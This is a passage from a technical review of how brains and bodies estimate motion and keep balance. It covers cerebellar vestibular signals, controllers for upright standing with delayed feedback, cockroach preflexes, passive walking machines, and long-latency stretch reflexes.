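| voluntary and imposed tilting | 47 | no significant difference in sensitivity |
| head held still after a voluntary or imposed tilt | 38 | no significant difference in firing rate |

Cells that were sensitive to imposed movement were also sensitive to voluntary movement. Equal averages alone would not show this, because some cells could have lost sensitivity while others gained it. Sensitivity to imposed movement accounted for 77% of the variation among cells in sensitivity to voluntary movement, and the timing of each cell's response was also preserved. The match was looser for movement in a cell's non-preferred direction, where the figure for sensitivity was 44%.

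When voluntary and imposed movement overlapped, firing followed the total. In the example above, the cells would have signalled 1.5 m/s², whereas Laurens's theory predicts 0.5 m/s². Mildren and Cullen did not group their cells into Laurens's tilt and movement types. However, about a third of the Purkinje cells in this region are the movement type, and if those had stopped firing during voluntary movement, the averages and correlations should have shown it.

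To isolate the motor command, the experimenters unexpectedly locked the small sled on some trials. A force sensor registered the monkey's push, but its head stayed still. Firing in the first 50 milliseconds of effort did not differ from firing in the 50 milliseconds before it. These trials alone are weak evidence against efference copies, because locking the head creates a mismatch between feedback from the neck and what the brain expects. Earlier work from Cullen's laboratory found that such a mismatch stops neurons at an early stage of vestibular processing from distinguishing voluntary from imposed movement. But the command did not affect the cells' firing in the free-movement trials either, where there was no mismatch.

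Tilt gave the same result. After an upward tilt, the cells fired at an average of 42 impulses per second if the experimenter had moved the head and 44 if the monkey had. After a downward tilt, the averages were 45 and 47.

In an earlier study that conflicts with this result, *Cerebellar re-encoding of self-generated head movements* (2017), Dugué, Tihy and colleagues reported that most Purkinje cells in the corresponding region of the rat respond differently to voluntary and imposed movements. Mildren and Cullen reply that the rats' voluntary movements contained much higher frequencies than the imposed ones, and that the imposed rotations moved the whole body and so barely stimulated the neck. About 95% of the monkey cells they tested responded to neck movement, so the difference in neck stimulation could matter a good deal. They also suggest that rats and monkeys may differ. Their own experiment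 matched the voluntary and imposed movements and is the better test for monkeys, but nobody has yet repeated it in rats.

"Ground truth" overstates what these cells carry. Laurens and colleagues had shown that when the canals give misleading input, cells in the same region signal accelerations that are not happening. Mildren and Cullen's results establish that the signal is the same whoever causes the movement, but they do not establish that it is correct.

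### Where the brain cancels self-generated motion

Other parts of the cerebellum do use motor commands. In the anterior vermis, further forward on the midline, Purkinje cells respond to commands to move the neck even when the head stays still, and their responses to movement shrink when the animal makes the movement itself. Mildren and Cullen describe how this suppression helps cancel responses to self-made movement in downstream neurons in the deep cerebellar and vestibular nuclei. Those neurons drive the reflexes that keep the body upright, and they respond strongly to an unexpected push but much less to the same movement when the animal intended it.

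Without cancellation, these reflexes would resist voluntary movement. Leaning forward to pick up a cup would trigger the same correction as being shoved from behind. There is therefore good evidence for a forward model, in the strict sense, in the anterior vermis.

When a person becomes upright, blood drains towards the legs and the body has to maintain blood pressure, whether the person chose to stand or a tilting bed raised them. A signal that cancelled voluntary movement would be useless for anticipating this. Mildren and Cullen note that the nodulus and uvula send signals to a part of the cerebellar nuclei concerned with arousal and automatic functions such as circulation, and they propose that these functions need the uncancelled signal. The proposal fits the anatomy, but they did not measure blood pressure or disrupt the signal to see what would fail.

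The 2026 result therefore rules out prediction from motor commands in the nodulus and uvula, which was an important part of Laurens's theory of what this region does. It also counts against the 2017 theory of Laurens and Angelaki if that theory places the comparison between predicted and actual movement there. The mathematics of their Kalman filter could still hold, since the brain might subtract the motor prediction at a later stage. The experiment does not count against the combination of canal and otolith signals, which Mildren and Cullen rely on to explain how the region can have a signal for orientation.

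### A model of gravity or a fixed transformation?

The remaining circuit is a state estimator that works from the senses alone. It uses two signals to infer gravity and acceleration, which no organ measures separately. Laurens and Angelaki call this part of the circuit an internal model of the physical equations that relate rotation to gravity. *COMPASS*, a computational study of orientation in altered gravity, similarly defines an internal model as a neural system that replicates the behaviour of a physical one.

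The circuit meets that standard. If the head rotates by 20 degrees, one can work out the new direction of gravity and find the matching state of the estimate, or let the circuit rotate the old state by 20 degrees. Both methods give the same result as long as the canals are accurate, so the circuit has a structural match with the geometry of tilting. The estimate's pull towards the otolith signal has no counterpart in physics, because nothing draws gravity towards the force on the crystals. The pull reflects only how animals usually move.

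No fixed weighting of canal and otolith signals can reliably tell tilt from acceleration. The same canal signal must change the estimated direction of gravity when a person is lying down but not when the person is upright, so the circuit has to combine present rotation with a stored estimate of that direction. When the stored estimate is wrong, the eyes move to compensate for an acceleration that does not exist. The circuit does more than the canals do, but a sceptic could still call it a fixed transformation, like a row of gears, because evolution could have set its connections. Nothing in the recordings shows that an animal can change the assumptions about gravity built into the circuit, or run it without present input from the ears.

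Spaceflight gives some evidence that the brain can change the assumption. On Earth, a centrifuge that pushes someone sideways as hard as gravity pulls down produces a total force 45 degrees from the vertical. In orbit only the sideways force remains, so the otolith signal is that of a person lying on one side. Carriot, Mackrous and Cullen (2021), in *Challenges to the Vestibular System in Space*, report that people in a centrifuge in orbit at first felt tilted by about 45 degrees, as on the ground. After 16 days they felt tilted by about 90 degrees, as if lying on their side. It is as if the brain kept adding the Earth's gravity to the otolith signal and then gradually stopped.

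That change could come from revising a model of gravity, or from giving less weight to some other cue, such as a habit of treating the direction of the feet as down. Carriot, Mackrous and Cullen think the brain both updates its model and reweights its senses. Adaptation alone would not prove that the brain uses a model, since a simple error-correcting rule can adjust the gain of the eye reflex without any description of what has changed.

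A better experiment would test whether learning carries over to movements the animal has not practised. Suppose a motion platform added a sideways acceleration whenever a monkey rolled its head, so that a 10-degree roll produced an otolith signal of 3.4 m/s² instead of 1.7. At first, the acceleration cells in the nodulus and uvula should signal the extra 1.7 m/s². If they adapted, this signal would fade, and an ordinary roll without the added acceleration would then produce a false signal in the opposite direction. The experimenter would next pitch the head forwards and double the otolith signal in the same way, without having trained the monkey on this movement.

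If the circuit has a single adjustable value for the strength of gravity, the cells should be nearly silent during the first pitch. If it has separately tuned connections for each direction, they should signal 1.7 m/s², as they did before training. Immediate transfer from roll to pitch would be strong evidence that the animal has a model of gravity it can revise. However, a general reduction in the cells' sensitivity could produce the same result, so the experimenter would also have to check that they still responded normally to straight-line movement. If the cells never adapted even to the practised roll, the circuit's fit to gravity would be more like a thermostat's fit to its heater, which comes from how someone wired it.

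## Standing upright: stiffness, delayed feedback and prediction

To stay upright, a person has to correct leans as well as sense them. The centre of mass of a standing body is about a metre above the ankles, and without a correcting force, the slightest lean would grow into a fall. The brain can combine the inner ear's estimate of tilt with vision and with signals from the muscles and skin, but a correction based on this information takes effect a tenth of a second or more after the body has moved. MIT's *Quiet Standing and Balance Control* describes a review of 213 papers on standing and reports that researchers still disagree about how brains and muscles manage it.

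### How fast a standing body falls

The simplest description treats the body as an inverted pendulum, a rigid rod that pivots at the ankles. When it leans by a small angle θ, gravity pulls it further over with a torque of m g h θ, where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the centre of mass above the ankles. For a person of 75 kg with a centre of mass at 0.95 m,

m g h = 75 × 9.81 × 0.95 = 699 newton metres per radian,

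or about 12 newton metres for each degree of lean. This number is also the critical stiffness. If the ankles acted as springs that resisted leaning by more than 699 newton metres per radian, they would return the body to upright by themselves. With weaker springs, the lean grows.

If we treat the mass as concentrated at its centre and let s be the ankle stiffness as a fraction of the critical value, then

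acceleration of θ = (g / h) × (1 − s) × θ.

Any lean then soon grows exponentially, and it multiplies by about 2.7 in each interval of

T = √(h / (g (1 − s))).

T is 0.31 s with no stiffness and 0.57 s with 70% of the critical stiffness. The table shows what happens to someone who starts at rest, leaning 1 degree, and does nothing to correct it.

| Ankle stiffness, % of critical | T | Lean after one second |
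|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 s | 12.5° |
| 60 | 0.49 s | 3.9° |
| 70 | 0.57 s | 3.0° |
| 80 | 0.70 s | 2.2° |
| 100 | no growth | 1.0° |

Real bodies also bend at the hips. Morasso, Cherif and Zenzeri (2019) note in *Quiet standing* that the hips move more than the ankles even when a person stands quietly. But when they simulated a body with both joints, its centre of mass swayed much like a single pendulum, so the single-pendulum model is reasonable for questions about the ankles.

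### Can springy ankles do it alone?

*Stiffness control of balance in quiet standing* (1998), by the biomechanist David Winter and colleagues, proposed that the stiffness of the ankle muscles keeps a standing person upright. In this account, the brain sets the muscles' tension, and their stiffness then resists every sway almost instantly. The proposal is attractive because it avoids the delay of neural feedback and leaves the nervous system little to do. If it were correct, standing would not require an internal model.

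Direct measurements mostly contradict the idea that ankle stiffness alone keeps a person upright. Morasso (2022), in *Integrating ankle and hip strategies for the stabilization of upright standing*, puts measured ankle stiffness at 60 to 80% of the critical value. Tensing the muscles harder doesn't add enough stiffness, because the calf muscles pull on the heel through the Achilles tendon, which stretches. Two springs in series are softer than either one alone. If the tendon alone provided 80% of the critical stiffness, even a perfectly rigid muscle could not raise the total above 80%. Morasso and his colleagues cite a detailed muscle model in which the ankle stayed too soft even when opposing muscles contracted as hard as they could.

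The estimates differ partly because stiffness and feedback are difficult to separate, as *Different stabilizing mechanisms but a common task-level aim in standing and walking* points out. To stay standing, a person must, on average, produce a torque that rises faster with lean than gravity's does. A plot of ankle torque against lean during ordinary sway will therefore tend to have a slope above the critical value, even if the nervous system supplies a third of that slope. To isolate the stiffness, experimenters have to turn the ankle and measure the torque before any reflex can respond. The size of the turn also matters, because muscles resist very small stretches more stiffly than larger ones.

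The remaining uncertainty about stiffness makes a large difference to how much the brain must compensate. For the 75 kg person, 80% stiffness leaves a shortfall of 140 newton metres per radian, and 60% leaves 280. Modellers choose different values within this range, which makes their controllers' tasks easier or harder.

Winter's idea may still be right about the hips. The hips support less mass than the ankles, and the centre of that mass is much closer to the joint. In the body that Morasso and his colleagues simulated, the critical stiffness was about 820 newton metres per radian at the ankle but only 166 at the hip. They gave the hip twice its critical stiffness and no feedback, and the simulation reproduced the way people's hips and ankles move together.

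### Continuous feedback with a delay

The most direct way to make up the shortfall at the ankle is feedback on the angle and velocity of the lean. Suppose the ankles have 70% of the critical stiffness and the feedback acts after 0.2 s. Then

67.7 × acceleration of θ = 210 θ − P × (θ 0.2 s ago) − D × (velocity of θ 0.2 s ago).

Here 67.7 is the body's moment of inertia (m h²), 210 is the shortfall in stiffness, and P and D are gains. P must exceed 210, or the body will slowly fall in whatever direction it leans.

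The delay makes velocity feedback essential. When the body is falling forward, its angle 0.2 s ago was smaller than its present angle by roughly 0.2 times its velocity. The correction is therefore too weak on the way down and too strong on the way back, which in effect pushes the body in the direction it is already moving. With P at 300, this push cancels about 0.2 × 300 = 60 units of D. The exact solution of the equation shows that oscillations grow if D is below 61. If D is above about 530, the velocity feedback itself becomes unstable.

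If the delay is too long, no choice of gains can stabilise the pendulum. For this idealised pendulum with feedback on angle and velocity, the delay must be shorter than √2 × T, which is 0.80 s with 70% stiffness and 0.44 s with none.

The controller does not predict where the body will be, and like the gains in the cruise control, P and D do not have to match the body closely. With P at 400 and D at 150, the controller could keep the 75 kg person upright even if that person picked up a 15 kg load at the height of the centre of mass.

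Controllers of this kind explain much of how people and animals balance. *Visual Modulation of Human Responses to Support Surface Translation* (2021) describes a model by Robert Peterka that adds weighted signals from the different senses. By adjusting the weights, it reproduces people's sway when the floor or the visual scene tilts. A more complicated model, in which the brain estimates disturbances and compensates for them, can describe the same kind of data. Lockhart and Ting found that a delayed-feedback rule accounted for the pattern of muscle activity in cats that suddenly lost their balance. The rule included the acceleration of the centre of mass, which produced a rapid early burst of activity. The burst disappeared after the cats lost their large sensory nerve fibres.

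### Switching the feedback off

In *A Model of Postural Control in Quiet Standing*, Asai, Tasaka and colleagues (2009) consider continuous feedback too fragile, because few combinations of gains keep the body stable with a delay of 0.2 s. The simple pendulum above is stable over a fair range of gains, but real muscles take time to build up force, which narrows that range. They propose instead switching the feedback off whenever the body is already returning to upright.

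This can work because an unstable pendulum does not always fall away from upright. Without feedback, its lean at time t is

θ = a × e^(t / T) + b × e^(−t / T),

where a is half of (starting lean + T × starting velocity). The first part grows and the second dies away. If the person leans forward by 1 degree and is moving back at 1.76 degrees per second, a is zero and the body coasts to upright with no help beyond its own stiffness. If it is moving back at 1.5 degrees per second, a is small but positive. The body then coasts to about half a degree, which takes 0.7 s, before it begins to fall forward again.

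Asai and colleagues' controller switches its feedback on and off according to the body's delayed angle and velocity. The feedback is off when these signals indicate that the body is returning fast enough, and on when they indicate that it is falling away or returning too slowly. The body would fall if the feedback were always off. Switching keeps the sway within bounds, even with feedback so weak that the body would sway in growing oscillations if that feedback were always on. Switching also works over a much larger range of gains than continuous feedback.

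Slow movements dominate human sway, and its power falls off more steeply with frequency above about 0.2 cycles per second than below. Unlike the continuous controller, the intermittent controller reproduces both slopes in simulation. This is useful evidence for intermittent control, though several different mechanisms could produce the same spectrum.

Asai's controller acts on where the body was 0.2 s ago and does not predict where it is now. Its switching rule relies on the body behaving like an unstable pendulum, which coasts towards upright if it is moving back at the right speed. But the rule does not need the exact speed. For the 75 kg person, that speed is 1.76 degrees per second for each degree of lean, whereas Morasso and his colleagues set the switching threshold at 0.4 in a similar controller. The rule fits the body only loosely, and it would be an exaggeration to call it a forward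 or inverse model.

With more joints, the rule has to contain more information about the body. Tanabe, Fujii and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of intermittent feedback control on robustness of human-like postural control system*, simulated a person on tiptoe with four joints. The controller has to find the growing part of the movement among four angles and four velocities. Tanabe and colleagues calculated the eight weights it needs from the equations of the uncontrolled body, and acknowledge that nobody has confirmed physiologically that people switch in this way. The weights amount to a fairly specific description of how the body falls, although the controller still predicts nothing. Morasso's two-joint controller needs less information because it follows only an imaginary line from the ankles to the centre of mass, whose movement a person could sense through pressure on the soles of the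 feet.

### Running a simulation between corrections

Gawthrop, Loram and colleagues (2014), in *Intermittent control models of human standing*, favour a controller that also acts intermittently but relies heavily on a model of the body. It works as follows:

1. From delayed measurements, it predicts the present angle and velocity of the body.
2. It starts an internal simulation of the body returning to upright from that state, and sends the muscles the commands that go with the simulated movement.
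3. When the simulation and the real body differ by more than a threshold, it makes a new prediction and restarts the simulation.

The controller therefore contains a forward model in the strict sense. Between corrections, it bases its commands on the simulation rather than on sensory input, which only determines when the simulation restarts. This is closer to offline use than anything in the eye reflex, although the simulation is always of the movement under way.

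Gawthrop and colleagues compared this design with one that, like Asai's, sends no command between corrections. They put both into the same mathematical framework, so the comparison concerns what the controller does while it waits and does not test prediction separately. Without noise, the body that receives no command between corrections keeps oscillating in a regular cycle, while the body controlled with the simulation returns to upright and stays there.

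With noise, both bodies sway irregularly and their movements look alike, because random disturbances keep pushing the simulated body away from upright and the growing part of its motion repeatedly carries it to the threshold. On a plot of angle against velocity, these excursions resemble a noisy version of the regular cycle. Gawthrop and colleagues also gave the controller a slightly wrong model of the body, which produced regular cycles even without noise. A regular sway could therefore come from a controller with no model or from one with an inaccurate one, and an irregular sway could come from either design. Recordings of quiet sway alone may never show which design is right.

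Gawthrop and colleagues think muscle recordings do settle the question. In quiet standing, all the muscles that cross the ankle are very rarely silent at once, which they say effectively rules out a controller that sends no command between corrections. This goes too far, because in models like Asai's only the feedback switches off. Tanabe and colleagues explicitly count steady muscle activity as part of the ankle's stiffness, and someone leaning forward 3 degrees needs about 37 newton metres of torque to stay there, so the muscles would be active throughout. A better test would be whether their activity between corrections stays steady or follows the changing pattern that an internal simulation would produce.

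### Maris's argument for a sensory model

In the controllers described so far, the brain receives the angle and velocity of the lean. In *Internal sensory models allow for balance control using muscle spindle acceleration feedback*, Maris (2024) considers what happens if it doesn't. Muscle spindles are stretch sensors inside the muscles, and physiologists disagree about whether they report the position and velocity of a joint when the muscle is active. There is wider agreement that the main type of spindle nerve fibre responds to acceleration.

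If the senses supplied angle and velocity, the best correction would be a fixed weighted sum of the two, and no model would be necessary. Maris calls feedback incomplete when it does not determine the angle and velocity. For a standing person of 85 kg and 1.85 m whose ankles have 64% of the critical stiffness, his figures imply that the part of the acceleration not caused by the muscles is

y = 2.86 × θ − 0.31 × (velocity of θ).

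At a given instant, the signal y is the same for a person who leans by 1 degree and is at rest as for one who leans by 1.5 degrees and is falling forward at 4.6 degrees per second, even though the second person needs a much stronger correction.

Maris's solution is a Kalman filter, the kind of state estimator that Laurens and Angelaki proposed for head velocity. It updates its estimates of angle and velocity according to

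rate of change of estimates = change expected from the body's dynamics and the command + L × (y − the y expected from the estimates).

The estimator uses an efference copy and two models. One model describes how the body moves. The other, the sensory model, predicts the signal for each combination of angle and velocity. L determines how much the estimates change when the actual signal differs from the predicted one.

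The person's own muscles also accelerate the body, and the brain must not mistake this for the effect of gravity. Maris considers two ways to prevent this mistake. Spindles contain small muscle fibres with their own nerve supply, so the nervous system could adjust them in step with the main muscle and keep self-made acceleration out of the signal. Alternatively, the estimator could use the command to predict the self-made acceleration and subtract it from the signal. In simulations with realistic limits on ankle torque, either method kept the body upright, with sway in the human range. When the estimator received the full acceleration without correcting for the muscles' share, the body fell at every noise level. A simulated bicycle gave similar results, except that a version with very twitchy steering stayed up only if the spindles removed the self-made acceleration.

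These simulations show that a sensory model is sufficient. They do not show that balance requires one, because the failures occurred in an estimator that had been left with a wrong model of its input. A much simpler controller can handle the same incomplete signal. Suppose the spindles have already removed the muscles' share, and the muscles accelerate the body by

−(2 × y + 1 s × rate of change of y).

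Substituting this into Maris's equation for the body gives a lean that dies away with a time constant of about half a second. The controller has two gains and makes no estimates. It gets the missing information about velocity from the rate of change of y. If it used only 2 × y, the body would oscillate more and more widely.

An estimator should do better when the signal is noisy, since taking a rate of change amplifies noise. So Maris's claim about optimal control still holds, but it is weaker than the claim that standing is impossible without a model. The simple controller also relies on the spindles to remove self-made acceleration. This is difficult because the commands to their small fibres have to match what the main muscles are about to do, so part of the prediction may have moved from the estimator into those commands.

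Maris also set the delay in these simulations to zero. He reports that the simulated bicycle falls at delays as short as 0.02 s if the controller doesn't compensate for them. He also reports that in separate work he added prediction to the estimator and could balance the bicycle with a delay of 0.56 s.

### Learning to stand with a longer delay

That figure matches a human experiment. In *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*, Rasman, Forbes and colleagues (2021) strapped people to an upright board that a motor could tip forwards and backwards. A plate under their feet measured the torque at their ankles, and a computer moved the board as an inverted pendulum would move under that torque. The computer could also delay the board's movement. The body's own delay is about 0.10 to 0.16 s, so adding 0.4 s brought the total to 0.50 to 0.56 s.

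At first, nobody could cope with the added 0.4 s delay. In the first minute, people hit the limits of the board's movement (6 degrees forwards and 3 degrees backwards) 18 times on average. Sixteen people then practised for 100 minutes over five days. In the last minute, they stayed within the limits 97% of the time, and four of them never touched a limit. Twelve of the sixteen returned about three months later and stayed within the limits for 88% of their first minute.

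Rasman and colleagues cite models in which feedback on angle and velocity cannot work with delays beyond about 0.30 to 0.34 s, however well the brain adjusts the gains. The limit for an idealised pendulum is slightly higher, at 0.44 s. This limit assumes no immediate stiffness, because the computer delays every torque that the plate measures, including the torque from the ankles' springiness. The people who learned to stand did so with delays longer than either limit, so adjusting two gains is unlikely to explain what they learned.

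Prediction with a forward model could explain it. In half a second the growing part of a fall becomes about five times larger, and the model could allow for this growth and for the effect of torques that the person has already produced but the board has not yet applied. Any error in the starting estimate would also grow fivefold, so people would still sway a lot, as they did. Even at its smallest, the variance of their sway velocity was about 38 times its value without the long delay.

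But the results do not require a predictor. Feedback that also uses acceleration, as in Lockhart and Ting's cats, can in theory tolerate a delay of up to 2 × T, or 0.62 s, though it would leave very little margin for noise. Intermittent feedback might also keep the body within a few degrees without making it stable, and the board caught people whenever they failed. Rasman and colleagues mention intermittent and predictive control as possible explanations and say they did not test between them.

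They did look for signs that people had come to expect the delay. In one test, the computer introduced a delay for 8 seconds at a time, and people pressed a button when the board seemed to move in an unexpected way. After training, they needed longer delays before they noticed. Rasman and colleagues conclude that the brain had learned to attribute the delayed motion to its own commands. However, training also reduced sway, and people may simply have pressed the button when they swayed a lot:

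| Test | Added delay | Variance of sway velocity, (°/s)² | Delays noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.10 s | 0.45 | 30% |
| after training | 0.15 s | 0.40 | 33% |
| before training | 0.15 s | 1.84 | 76% |
| after training | 0.20 s | 1.34 | 65% |
| after training | 0.25 s | 2.20 | 87% |

When people's sway was similar before and after training, they noticed about as many delays. Their calf muscles also responded similarly in the vestibular test, in which researchers stimulated the balance nerves with a weak current behind the ears. The median response was 14.0 units with an added delay of 0.2 s before training and 14.1 with 0.5 s after training, and the variance of sway velocity was 6.5 and 7.0. A brain that relied less on the inner ear whenever the body swayed violently would produce this pattern without expecting any particular delay.

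Rasman and colleagues reply to this with an earlier experiment that linked the current to people's own head movements. Balance and muscle responses recovered within minutes when the current followed the head, but not when equally strong current was unrelated to people's movements. People in the first condition seem to have learned a relation between movement and sensation, which a general reduction in sensitivity cannot explain. This experiment is better evidence for a learned expectation than the delay experiment, but it does not show that the expectation controls the ankles.

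Training with a delay of 0.4 s also improved people's balance at delays they had not practised. The variance of their sway velocity fell from 0.18 to 0.05 with almost no added delay, and from 6.5 to 0.5 with an added 0.2 s. A predictor fixed at 0.4 s would predict too far ahead when the computer removed the delay, so people should have stood worse than before training. If they learned to predict, their predictor must also have adjusted to the current delay, which the standing models with a fixed delay cannot do.

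## Muscles, legs and stretch reflexes: what bodies correct before the brain does

Corrections that rely on nerves are always delayed, but muscles and tendons resist some disturbances at once. An active muscle pulls harder when stretched, especially when stretched quickly, even if the nerve signal to it has not changed. Ian Brown and Gerald Loeb called this stabilising effect a preflex, because it resembles a reflex but starts before any nerve can respond.

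Berret and Jean (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*, use a simple equation for the two muscles that bend and straighten the elbow:

torque = 40 (a − b) − (a + b) × (20 θ + 2 × velocity of θ)

Here a is the activation of the bending muscle and b is the activation of the straightening muscle, each between 0 and 1. The angle θ is in radians and the torque is in newton metres. The difference between a and b turns the joint, while their sum determines how strongly the joint resists being moved. If both activations are 0.2, a push that turns the elbow by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) immediately meets an opposing torque of 0.8 newton metres. Neither activation has changed, although the nervous system had to set both in advance.

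### Cockroaches and a very small cannon

Jindrich and Full (2002), in *Dynamic stabilization of rapid hexapedal locomotion*, tested whether preflexes help a running animal. They bolted miniature cannons to the backs of cockroaches. Black powder fired a steel ball to the right, and the recoil pushed the insect to the left in less than 10 milliseconds. This gave the insect sideways momentum equal to about 85% of its forward momentum. Its sideways velocity rose to 21 centimetres per second, compared with a maximum of about 2.5 in ordinary running.

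On average, the sideways velocity began to fall 13 milliseconds after the start of the kick and was back to normal after 27. A cockroach's foot stays on the ground for about 50 milliseconds, so the animal could often recover without taking a new step. It did so in five of the seven trials when the kick came in the first half of a step.

A reflex could hardly have acted so quickly. The shortest estimated time from a stimulus to a nerve signal at the muscle is 6.5 milliseconds, in a smaller species that probably has faster reflexes. The muscles of the species in the experiment then need almost 10 milliseconds to begin producing force. These delays add up to more than 16 milliseconds, although the fastest reflex anyone had measured in a cockroach took 14. Jindrich and Full did not record from the muscles, so they could not rule out a very fast reflex. They concluded only that preflexes contribute.

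They also found that the cockroaches recovered much as a mass on a spring with a damper would:

sideways acceleration = −3,800 × displacement − 26 × velocity

in metres and seconds. After a brief kick, this equation brings the sideways velocity to zero in about 23 milliseconds. For an animal that weighs 4 grams with its cannon, the spring has a stiffness of 15 newtons per metre. The way cockroaches sway in ordinary running implies 16, so the same springiness could account for both. However, only 11 of the 237 trials met the criteria for analysis, and the estimated stiffness varied widely among them, so the agreement may be partly luck.

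Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrain* (2015) describes a different experiment that did record muscle activity, as cockroaches ran over obstacles up to three times as high as their hips. The researchers detected no change in the activation of key control muscles or in the precise coordination of the legs. They might have missed a small change, but the result is what one would expect if the legs absorbed the bumps mechanically.

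### Walking downhill without a controller

McGeer (1990) showed that a machine can walk without a nervous system. His two-legged walkers had no motors or controllers, but once started on a shallow slope, they settled into a steady gait that looked much like human walking. Bhounsule (2017), in *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, explains that McGeer's walker had an inner and an outer pair of legs, which limited its motion to the front-back plane. It also had to be launched correctly.

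During each step, such a machine is an inverted pendulum and is falling over, like the standing body in the previous section. *Essentials of dynamic walking*, a thesis from Delft, points out that this does not matter as long as the whole cycle is stable. The walker's energy shows how that can happen. Each step down the slope adds the same amount of energy, G, while each footfall removes a fixed share of the energy the walker has. If that share is 20%, then

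energy after the next footfall = 0.8 × (energy now + G).

The energy settles at 4G. A walker that starts with 10% too much energy has 8% too much after one step and about 1% too much after ten. The collisions therefore correct the speed although nothing measures it. But a walker that starts with too little energy cannot get over its front leg and falls back. This calculation leaves out the swinging leg, which has to arrive in time to catch the body.

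Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a walker with only two legs, so it could also fall sideways. It had curved feet, soft heels and mechanically constrained arms. It weighed 4.8 kg and walked at 0.51 metres per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees, using 1.3 watts, all of it from gravity. Walking a kilometre at that rate would use as much energy as lifting the machine 54 metres.

On level ground G is zero, so the walker in the example would lose 20% of its energy at every footfall and soon stop or fall. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that could walk on level ground because small sources of power replaced gravity. They used less control and less energy than other powered robots. Machine Design's *They walk like men* contrasts them with the humanoid robot Asimo, which controls the angle of every joint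 at all times. The new robots were much less versatile, and BioEd Online's *Robots toddle along with human efficiency* reports that two of them could only go forwards.

A passive walker has no part that predicts its movement or computes commands. Its masses, leg lengths and feet must suit walking, but the machine does not use a description of them.

### Stretch reflexes in order of speed

Animals with nerves can add to what their bodies do mechanically. Kurtzer (2015), in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*, divides the responses of arm muscles to a sudden push according to when they occur:

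| Response | Time after the push | Usual trigger | Effect of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| short-latency reflex | 20–45 ms | stretch of the same muscle | none |
| long-latency reflex | 50–100 ms | stretch of the same muscle or others | larger if the person resists, but still present if the person yields |
| voluntary reaction | 100 ms or later | almost any sensation | the person can suppress it |

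The short-latency reflex runs entirely through the spinal cord. The long-latency reflex also involves the brainstem and the motor cortex, the part of the brain's surface most directly concerned with movement.

A stretch reflex needs only a simple rule. Kawaharazuka, Koga and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Stretch Reflex for the Upper Limb of Musculoskeletal Humanoids*, added one to a robot whose motors move its arms by pulling wires. If the tension in a wire jumped by more than 15 newtons between readings, the motor shortened the wire by a fixed amount and then gradually let it out again. After seven blows to the forearm, the elbow had shifted by 1.3 degrees without the reflex and by 0.1 to 0.5 degrees with it. The rule contains no information about the arm's mass or how its joints are arranged.

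The reflex had to suit the rest of the controller. In another test, the researchers dropped a 3.6 kg dumbbell in a bag onto the forearm while a slower feedback loop held the elbow at a right angle. Without the reflex, the arm settled in 1.8 seconds. With the reflex, the arm settled in 2.5 seconds when the motor let the wire out over one second, 4.0 seconds when the motor took three, and 0.4 seconds when the motor took five.

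### A push at the elbow that moves the shoulder

A reflex that responds only to its own muscle can make mistakes in an arm with several joints, because a torque at one joint also moves the others. For an adult arm at rest with the elbow at a right angle, plausible values are

shoulder torque = 0.25 × shoulder acceleration + 0.06 × elbow acceleration

elbow torque = 0.06 × shoulder acceleration + 0.06 × elbow acceleration

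with bending counted as positive. If something bends the shoulder with a torque of 1 newton metre, the shoulder accelerates at 5.3 radians per second squared. If something instead straightens the elbow with the same torque, the shoulder accelerates just as much in the same direction. Both pushes stretch the muscle at the back of the shoulder equally, but only a push on the shoulder itself has to be opposed by a torque there.

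Kurtzer, Andrew Pruszynski and Stephen Scott used this ambiguity in a 2008 experiment. A robot attached to the arm applied a torque to either the shoulder or the elbow, and they chose the torques so that the shoulder bent in nearly the same way in both cases. The short-latency reflex of the shoulder muscle was the same in both cases, but the long-latency reflex was stronger when the robot pushed on the shoulder.

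They also had the robot push on both joints at once so that only the elbow moved. According to the first equation, this requires a shoulder torque of 0.06 times the elbow's acceleration. The shoulder muscle did not stretch and had no short-latency reflex. But in the long-latency period its activity rose when the elbow bent and fell when the elbow straightened, which was the right response to the shoulder torque.

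The shoulder muscle's own stretch could not have produced these differences, so the nervous system must have combined it with information about the elbow in a way that suits the arm's mechanics. Kurtzer calls this ability "knowledge of limb dynamics", a term he uses broadly to include forward models, inverse models and simpler rules for coordinating joints.

A simple circuit could have this kind of knowledge. In the example, the push on the shoulder changes the elbow's velocity at −5.3 radians per second squared, and the push on the elbow changes it at −22. A fixed weighted sum of the two accelerations recovers the shoulder torque in each case:

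- push on the shoulder: 0.25 × 5.3 − 0.06 × 5.3 = 1.0
- push on the elbow: 0.25 × 5.3 − 0.06 × 22 = 0

The shoulder muscle needs only input from the elbow's stretch sensors, through connections of the right strength. These connections would be a small inverse model, since they turn movement into torque, but they would not predict anything. The model could be wrong, because the correct strengths change as the elbow straightens. The connections seem to be adjustable. When researchers locked people's shoulders so that the shoulder muscles no longer had to counter the effects of elbow movement, the long-latency responses at the shoulder shrank with practice.

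The spinal cord can also do more than the division into short and long latencies suggests. In experiments on the elbow and wrist, a robot moved both joints so that the hand went furthest off target when the triceps stretched least. The spinal reflex of the triceps depended on how far the hand was displaced rather than how much the muscle stretched. When people turned their arms over, so that the same wrist movement had the opposite effect on the hand's position, the pattern of the reflex reversed.

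### How little a predictor needs

Some researchers think that long-latency reflexes rely on an estimate of the arm's current state. Crevecoeur and Scott (2013), in *Priors Engaged in Long-Latency Responses to Mechanical Perturbations Suggest a Rapid Update*, note that using delayed feedback directly tends to make the arm unstable. Crevecoeur and Kurtzer (2018), in *Long-latency reflexes for inter-effector coordination reflect a continuous state-feedback controller*, compared several kinds of controller with the evidence and concluded that continuous feedback based on the state of the body describes the reflexes best.

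Such a controller can be very small. Li (2024), in *Toward Neuronal Implementations of Delayed Optimal Control*, considers a muscle whose force changes in small steps of time and a nervous system whose corrections arrive two steps late. The optimal controller has the form

command = K₀ × present force + K₁ × last command + K₂ × the command before that.

The last two terms are efference copies of commands that have not yet reached the muscle. With the best values of K₀, K₁ and K₂, the sum is proportional to the force the muscle will produce two steps later. The controller therefore predicts this force with a forward model that consists only of the ratios between those three values.

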